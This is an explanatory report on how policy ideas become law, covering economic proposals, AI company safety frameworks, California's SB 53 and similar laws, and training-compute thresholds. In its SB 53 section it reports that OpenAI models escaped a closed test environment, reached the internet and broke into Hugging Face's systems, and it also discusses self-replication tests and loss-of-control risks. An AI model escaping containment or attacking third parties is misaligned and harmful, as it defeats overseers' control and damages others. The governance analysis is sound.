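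**Nominal GDP targeting.** Nominal GDP is the value of everything a country produces, measured at current prices, so it grows by roughly the sum of real growth and inflation. McCallum (2011), in *Nominal GDP Targeting*, explains that a central bank would set its target by adding its preferred inflation rate to the economy's long-run real growth rate. With a target of 4 per cent, it would aim for 1 per cent inflation when output grew by 3 per cent, and 3 per cent inflation when output grew by 1 per cent. Some supporters also wanted the bank to make up for past misses. If nominal GDP grew by only 1 per cent one year, the bank would aim for about 7 per cent the next, which would support a recovery after a slump.

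Nominal GDP targeting was popular with academics in the 1980s and returned after the financial crisis. Koenig, in *All in the Family*, lists the economists Paul Krugman and Christina Romer among its advocates in 2011. Sumner (2011), in *Re-Targeting the Fed*, also argued for it. The Federal Reserve's policy committee discussed it in November 2011, and staff simulations suggested that it could in principle strengthen the recovery, according to minutes quoted by Woolsey (2011) in *FOMC Minutes on Nominal GDP targeting*. The chair, Ben Bernanke, said the committee had no plans to change course. In December 2012 Mark Carney, the incoming governor of the Bank of England, suggested a nominal GDP target for countries whose interest rates were stuck near zero, but Britain kept its inflation target.

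At the same November meeting, the Federal Reserve discussed announcing an explicit inflation goal. Many participants saw merit in one, according to the minutes quoted in *The FOMC Narrowly Dodges Some Bad Policies* (2011), a critical commentary, and the Fed announced a goal of 2 per cent in January 2012. The committee considered this proposal and a nominal GDP target under the same chair and in the same weak economy. But many countries had used inflation targets for years, while no central bank was using a nominal GDP target, as Magyar Nemzeti Bank, Hungary's central bank, pointed out soon afterwards.

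### Explanations that fit both groups

Crises do little to explain which ideas became policy. The Chicago Plan failed even though it appeared during the worst banking crisis in American history, and so did nominal GDP targeting, which returned to favour after the deepest recession since the 1930s. Emissions trading succeeded without depending on any single crisis, and Britain's independent central bank followed an election. The debt crisis of 1982 did make the Basel Accord possible, but crises also create openings for rival proposals, as the Chicago economists found.

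A simple number does no better. "One hundred per cent" is at least as easy to remember as 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

Expert consensus also looks like a surprisingly weak explanation for adoption. Economists agreed more visibly on the carbon tax than on any of the four successes, and the first Basel Accord owed almost nothing to academic economists. *The mobility of economists and the diffusion of policy ideas*, a 2011 study by Kogut and Macpherson, offers more evidence that economists matter. It examined when countries adopted privatisation, central bank independence and pension reform, using hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country yet to adopt a policy will do so in the next period. Countries with more American-trained economists were more likely to adopt, and how far economists agreed on a policy also helped to explain the timing. Pension reform was a partial exception,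 because the World Bank promoted it while economists still disagreed.

Macpherson's companion study of privatisation used data on 13,422 economists, according to Foss (2007) in *Enacting Privatization*. It compared those trained at Chicago with those from other American universities, and found that the difference between them disappeared as Chicago's ideas became more widely accepted. One reader suggested instead that mainstream American economists everywhere had come to support privatisation on technical grounds, so where they had trained no longer mattered.

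These studies include countries that did not adopt a policy, which makes them better evidence than a collection of success stories. But all three policies spread, so the results cannot explain why other ideas were never adopted anywhere. Counting doctorates also cannot fully separate the economists' influence from a government's existing plans, since a government that already wants market reforms may recruit people trained to carry them out. Expert agreement may speed up an idea that is already spreading but be unable to overcome strong domestic opposition, which would make the findings compatible with the carbon tax's failure.

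### Explanations that partly separate them

All four successes had an insider with authority: Gordon Brown, Roger Douglas, Paul Volcker and President Bush. Currie, Wyden and Carney were insiders in the failed cases, but none of them could make the decision alone, and none made the original proposal a condition of supporting anything else. By contrast, EDF refused to support an acid rain bill without a cap. Having an insider therefore seems close to necessary, but not sufficient.

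Christensen compared tax reform in New Zealand, Ireland, Norway and Denmark and found that economists' positions inside the state affected how far each country's reforms went. Comparing four countries allows a closer look than a large dataset does, but the four differ in many other ways. The influence of economists is also hard to separate statistically from the effect of a crisis. Hallerberg and Wehner (2013) report in *Policymakers' economics backgrounds vary substantially across EU and OECD countries* that governments are 22 per cent more likely to appoint someone with an economics doctorate to head the central bank during a banking crisis. A reform that follows may be due to the new governor, the crisis or both.

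Insiders also choose which outside experts to hear. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited science-based policy work, they cited think tanks more than any other source, but congressional committees favoured think tanks close to the majority party. This suggests that a cross-party alliance like Project 88 would be harder to build now, although citations do not show which proposals became law.

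A working example helps, whether domestic or foreign. Independent central banks had the Bundesbank, the Basel negotiators had British and European risk weights, and the acid rain law had the lead programme. New Zealand's inflation target was the only success without one. Two of the three failures had no close example, although Britain had required backing for bank notes, but not deposits, since 1844. The third, the carbon tax, had several, including Sweden's, in place since 1991, and Canada's national version with rebates, introduced in 2019. Canada's did not help the cause, since the government dropped the charge on consumers in 2025 after a long campaign against it.

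In six of the seven cases, ideas with little visible cost to powerful groups were adopted, and ideas with higher visible costs failed. Congress gave electricity companies free allowances, and Japan's banks could count part of their share gains as capital. Central bank independence and inflation targets charged nobody directly. The Chicago Plan, at least in Cutting's version, threatened the way banks made money. A carbon tax would have raised the price people paid each time they filled their cars, while the rebate arrived separately. Admati and Hellwig's proposal for much more bank equity met resistance similar to that faced by the Chicago Plan. Nominal GDP targeting is the exception, because it failed even though it threatened no obvious industry.

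All three failed ideas had a rival that was already in operation or familiar to officials. Deposit insurance had stopped the bank runs, clean energy tax credits had existed for decades, and inflation targeting had a long record abroad. In the successful cases, the existing policy had usually failed in public. Canada's money supply targets had not held down inflation, Britain had been forced out of the exchange rate mechanism, and more than 70 acid rain bills had died in Congress. This explanation is open to hindsight, because we can always find a rival for an idea that lost. A fairer test would be to check, before the decision, whether officials already had a tolerable alternative.

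*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) provides some evidence for this. It followed 73 randomised trials in which 30 American cities tested changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27 per cent of cases. According to Collins's *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, they adopted 30 per cent of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of those that appeared to do harm. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested a change to a message it already sent rather than a new one. The same pattern held for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so the researchers blamed organisational inertia more than expense. Rewording a letter is far easier than reforming a banking system, but even with good evidence and no powerful opponents, cities mostly adopted changes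 that fitted their existing routines.

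## Company safety frameworks: from voluntary promises to statute

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. These are written policies on how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The European Union has similar rules. The first of these laws came two years after the first published proposal, whereas emissions trading took twenty-four years to go from proposal to law. Legislators could move quickly partly because several companies already had such policies. The American laws omit the most demanding part of the original idea, a promise to stop building stronger models whenever safeguards fall behind.

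### How an if-then commitment works

The core of a safety framework is the if-then commitment. A developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stated safeguards, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards or hold the model back. For example, if a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the developer might have to block requests for such help and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

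Early thresholds could be quite mechanical. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic set one at a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks that tested whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Current thresholds depend more on judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes one for automated AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could bring on every other danger sooner. The route from test to decision is roughly this:

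1. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. If they could, they have crossed the threshold.
2. If not, it asks whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubled progress would fit two years' gains into one, which is 9 × 9 = 81 times.
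3. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. If AI did far more of the research but other sources of progress slowed, so that the total gain stayed at 9 times, the model would not cross the threshold.
4. Anthropic treats a model that crosses it as "highly capable". If the public version of its next risk report leaves out information that readers need to judge the danger, an outside expert must review the full version.
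5. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether to continue. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Anthropic may therefore carry on in a close race with a careless rival, although it must publish its reasons and says it would strongly consider pausing. Step 3 is also hard for outsiders to check. A chimney monitor can measure sulphur, but checking this step requires an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

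### From ARC Evals to Seoul

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) credits the general approach to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR. A week later, the group published its own proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which asks developers to state which capabilities would make further development unsafe, what protections they need, how they will test, whether they are prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that they keep their commitments.

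METR designed the proposal to appeal both to people who feared a catastrophe and to people who thought such fears premature. Development would halt if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue if they did not. METR also hoped that voluntary policies would be a testbed for regulation. A month later, after readers complained, it clarified that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

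Anthropic based the structure of its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI safety level required stricter security and testing than the one below. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them advanced faster than its safety procedures. In a footnote, it added that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed the same risk.

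OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments were not legally binding and carried no penalties, and some signatories missed the deadline.

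### California's veto and second attempt

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, tried to give the state more control through a bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The attorney general could have sued developers, and a judge rather than the company would have made the final decision on what was reasonable.

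Much of the technology industry opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He also asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative.

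Experts published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces California's present approach to that report. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. To address both risks, the experts proposed letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, while requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving public bodies the means to check it.

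Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added capability thresholds to it on the report's recommendation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers also weakened the bill in response to industry lobbying. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

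SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. Each developer must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

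The law requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. It also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU published its version two months before Newsom signed SB 53. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the safety chapter of its Code of Practice describes one accepted way to do so. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories must set risk tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They must send a report to the EU's AI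 Office by the time they release a model, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but the AI Office can challenge them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. In October, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that Newsom's signature on California's law would give New York Governor Kathy Hochul political cover and that the two laws might become more alike. Hochul signed the Act in December on condition that the legislature replace most of it with wording close to California's. The Act also lost an audit requirement during negotiations that featured "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center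 for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states now use "the same core regulatory template". Illinois was the first to add an annual independent audit, which will start in 2028. The auditor will check whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

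| | Date | Main requirement | Maximum penalty | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Publish a framework; hold back models above its risk thresholds | None | The company |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | Follow a safety plan; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | The company first, then the courts |
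| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | July 2025 | Assess systemic risks; proceed only if they are acceptable | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
| SB 53, California | In force January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation | The company |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | The company |
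| SB 315, Illinois | In force January 2027 | Much the same, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | The company |

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum penalty is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

### What the laws lost and gained

Each of the three state laws requires a company to publish its own rules and penalizes it for breaking them, but none sets a safety standard. In principle, a company could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years and still comply, as long as it described the threshold honestly.

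METR had asked developers to promise to pause, and the companies at Seoul accepted a version of that promise for extreme cases. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have replaced the promise with a legal ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The laws that the governors signed contain no such ban. Only the EU's Code still includes a commitment not to proceed when the risk is too high, and the company is the first to judge whether it is.

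A company that puts a promise to pause in its SB 53 framework must keep it or risk a fine, but it can remove the promise by publishing a new version with an explanation. The risk of a fine gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since a rival that promised nothing could not be fined for breaking its word.

The laws also cover companies that never volunteered, prohibit misleading statements about compliance, and require reports to public officials, none of which voluntary policies could do. They also define catastrophe more broadly. Anthropic's first policy concerned events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

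### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a third version. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest safeguards are in the second group. In return, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals, grade its progress towards them, and issue a risk report every three to six months.

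Test results had been less clear than the policy assumed. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and its results were still ambiguous. Such trials also finish only after stronger models are available.

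Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous thresholds, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the planned safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

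This is the time inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described. A promise to pause is easy to make while dangerous models are years away, but keeping it may look unwise once they are close and rivals will not stop. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are hard to change, but a company that can rewrite its own policy cannot easily adopt such a rule, and none of the state laws imposes one.

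Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR present the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that the company had always been free to revise its policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had presented the commitment as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless.

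The 2023 text, especially its footnote about other companies' models, supports the critics' view of what Anthropic had led people to expect. Karnofsky's defence is stronger on whether the change was foreseeable. METR's own proposal allowed a developer to continue if rivals made stopping pointless, but the developer had to exhaust the alternatives first and state openly that its work was no longer safe. Version 3 keeps part of this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

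### Tested text or self-written rules

METR predicted in 2023 that companies' experience with these policies, and the staff who gained it, would become "immensely valuable resources" for rule-makers. This has largely proved true. Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the stricter safeguards it switched on in May 2025 proved affordable. The frameworks showed legislators that publishing one was possible and gave them a working example, as the lead programme did for the people who wrote the acid rain law.

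But voluntary practice mainly tested whether companies could write safety frameworks, run the evaluations and apply moderately expensive safeguards. It did not show that the thresholds were in the right place, or that a company would stop when its policy required it to. The state laws kept the parts that companies had shown they could carry out.

The opposing view is that firms wrote their own rules. Even under Basel II, which let banks estimate their own risks, supervisors set the formula for calculating capital requirements and the minimum capital banks had to hold. Under SB 53, the company chooses its risk thresholds, how to test for them and how to respond if they are crossed. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," says Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies.

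Anthropic's record illustrates this. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025, about a week before it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published both changes, which many companies would not have done, and gave technical reasons that may well have been sound. But a regulated firm would normally have to persuade somebody else before relaxing a requirement it was about to face.

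Letting companies write the first rules is reasonable when nobody knows where the thresholds should be, but it is much harder to defend if nobody checks whether companies follow those rules. ARI, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

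### The first year under SB 53

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, came five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such independence and relied on substitute measures. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation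 "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company promises to assess each new model for the same four dangers as the EU's Code and to assign it a risk tier for each. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of three violations. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the three major models released since May. Those reports used the older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

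OpenAI says it is "confident" that it has complied. It may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 requires a public summary of the risk assessment for each new model, so it would be hard to justify leaving out a whole category.

Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The attorney general may therefore be unable to enforce either company's best-known promises.

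In the most serious incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told KQED that it was the first very big example of a highly capable model doing this "in a way that actually harmed a third party". State officials said that the hack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, which defines most reportable incidents by death or injury. Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the broader bill (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

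In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The United States Studies Centre had described OpenAI's earlier position as soft support, with a warning about conflicting state laws. Also in August, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack, and he subpoenaed the company in late September. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in.

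No official figures on incidents exist yet. California's emergency services office must publish annual reports on them starting in January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The reports will combine and anonymize the data, so readers will not learn which company reported what.

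## Training compute thresholds: a research measure written into law

The laws on safety frameworks apply only to the most powerful AI models, and most of them identify those models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers first collected these figures to study how fast AI was growing. In October 2023 an American executive order set a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and in June 2024 the European Union adopted a threshold of 10²⁵. Neither text gives a reason why danger should begin at its threshold.

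### How to count the operations

The operations are mostly multiplications and additions, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The legal limits apply to the total number of operations, though news reports often describe them as operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed.

For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate:

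C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

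6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was trained with more compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but less than the 10²⁶ threshold in the American executive order and Californian law.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) estimated the cost of reaching each threshold. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so reaching 10²⁶ takes about 35 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, plus 50% for failed runs and bugs, that costs about $104 million. Reaching 10²⁵ costs about $10 million.

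### Why researchers chose it

A regulator that wants a company to protect a dangerous model from theft has to act before the model is finished. Capability tests come too late for this, but developers plan large training runs carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several other practical advantages. A company cannot easily cut its training compute without making a worse model, whereas it might adjust its score on a particular test. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. And because large training runs are so expensive, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms.

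Training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. In experiments, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models that make fewer errors are usually more capable, though some abilities appear abruptly. More capable models can usually cause more harm, but how much also depends on who uses them and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

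### Who proposed the numbers

To set a compute threshold, officials needed to know which models it would cover. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published a dataset of the compute used to train notable AI systems since the 1950s. It showed that training compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010. Lennart Heim, one of the coauthors, later wrote much of the case for using compute in regulation.

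*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, mentioned 10²⁶ in an appendix, only as an example of a threshold, and made no definite recommendation. They suggested exempting models below that figure so that small developers and academics could be sure the rules did not apply to them. They estimated in a footnote that reaching it would cost nearly $100 million or more. They did not think any general-purpose model of the time had sufficiently dangerous abilities.

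Three months later, on 30 October, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. According to reporting by Politico, summarised in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND staff helped to draft the reporting rules. No public document seems to show who chose 10²⁶, or whether the drafters took it from the July paper.

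The order most likely set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations because that was just beyond existing models. It was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, so the order covered no known general-purpose model and imposed no immediate burden. Scott Wiener gave a similar reason for using 10²⁶ in SB 1047, his vetoed California bill. In a letter quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, he called it a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm.

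The best-known general argument for the approach, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Girish Sastry, Heim and others, appeared in February 2024, after the order. It argues that compute suits regulation because governments can detect it, deny access to it and measure it, and because few companies make the chips. Some of the same researchers had made parts of this case before the order, so, unlike New Zealand's inflation target, the order did not come wholly before the theory.

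Negotiators of the EU's AI Act took up compute thresholds late in 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that they considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations before settling on 10²⁵ in December. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, the American order had become a benchmark for them. The published record does not explain why they set the EU threshold ten times lower than the American one, but the lower figure fits the Act's aim of covering models that match the most advanced ones. The EU threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini Ultra.

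The Basel Committee's 8 per cent capital ratio and the usual 2 per cent inflation target were also convenient round numbers, and officials did not derive either from an estimate of harm. But a percentage keeps much the same meaning as an economy grows, while the abilities a model can gain from 10²⁶ operations of training change with every improvement in training methods.

### What the line misses

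The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab. Hooker called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that nobody had justified either number, and that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

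The formula also includes the number of training tokens. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The estimated training compute is therefore 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama, the better model, used about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker, but the gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in parameters.

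Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Both observations can be true, because a new ability tends to appear first in a very large model and later in models trained with less compute. A compute threshold is therefore reasonably good at finding the first model with a dangerous ability but poor at finding later ones.

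Better training methods make this problem worse every year. One estimate, now several years old, is that they halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need only 6 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's line. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more models over both lines. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A fixed line can therefore become too broad and too narrow at once. Heim and Koessler give reasons both for lowering it, to keep up with efficiency, and for raising it, to concentrate on the newest models.

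Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Estimates cited by Heim and Koessler suggest that some techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations might then perform like one trained with more than 10²⁶. The EU counts the compute a developer uses for such improvements before release. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because it usually added only about 1 per cent to the total and companies would have to keep remeasuring it. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. California's SB 53 also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

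Neither law counts the compute a model uses when it answers a question. Many recent models work through a problem at length before replying, and do better the longer they work. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it, though he doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times more compute per answer. Adding this compute to the total would be difficult because the amount depends on how people use the model.

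A company could also deliberately stay below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, to get similar abilities with much less compute. Hooker warned in 2024 that Goodhart's law would apply, partly because the rules did not specify exactly which operations to count.

### The case for a first filter

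Heim and Koessler accept many of these limits and argue that a compute threshold should only identify which models deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. EU law already treats large websites this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it creates, but reaching that number does not prove that it is harmful.

This defence works well for the executive order, which mainly asked for information. It also fits the AI Act, which only presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. The developer can present evidence to rebut this, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. California's law, SB 53, does less to catch dangerous models below its threshold. An earlier version would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous,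 but legislators removed this requirement. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

A compute threshold also becomes harder to defend as the rules it triggers become more expensive to follow. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, thought the order's threshold was a "plausible first draft" for getting a few large companies to talk to the government. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he doubted that it would work for rules that imposed real costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models. A company that spends enormous sums on AI research is easy to identify, even if its techniques change.

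California and New York added a revenue test to the compute threshold, and the main duties apply only to developers that meet both. This spares small companies, but a start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue would also escape most of the duties.

### Repeal and survival

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. The Biden administration also used the 10²⁶ threshold in an export rule it issued in its last days, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

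By then other lawmakers had copied the measure. CSIS finds that the order's figure is still the reference point for most state bills.

| Rule | Compute line | Other test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer can contest; Commission can add smaller models | In force |
| SB 1047, California | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
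| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10²⁶ | Same revenue test | In force from January 2027 |

The states did not copy the lower threshold for biological models. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold of 10²⁶ will miss them. They can still be dangerous. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-design model, it generated tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours. But a threshold low enough to include these tools would also cover many laboratories, and Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute predicts danger in biology at all.

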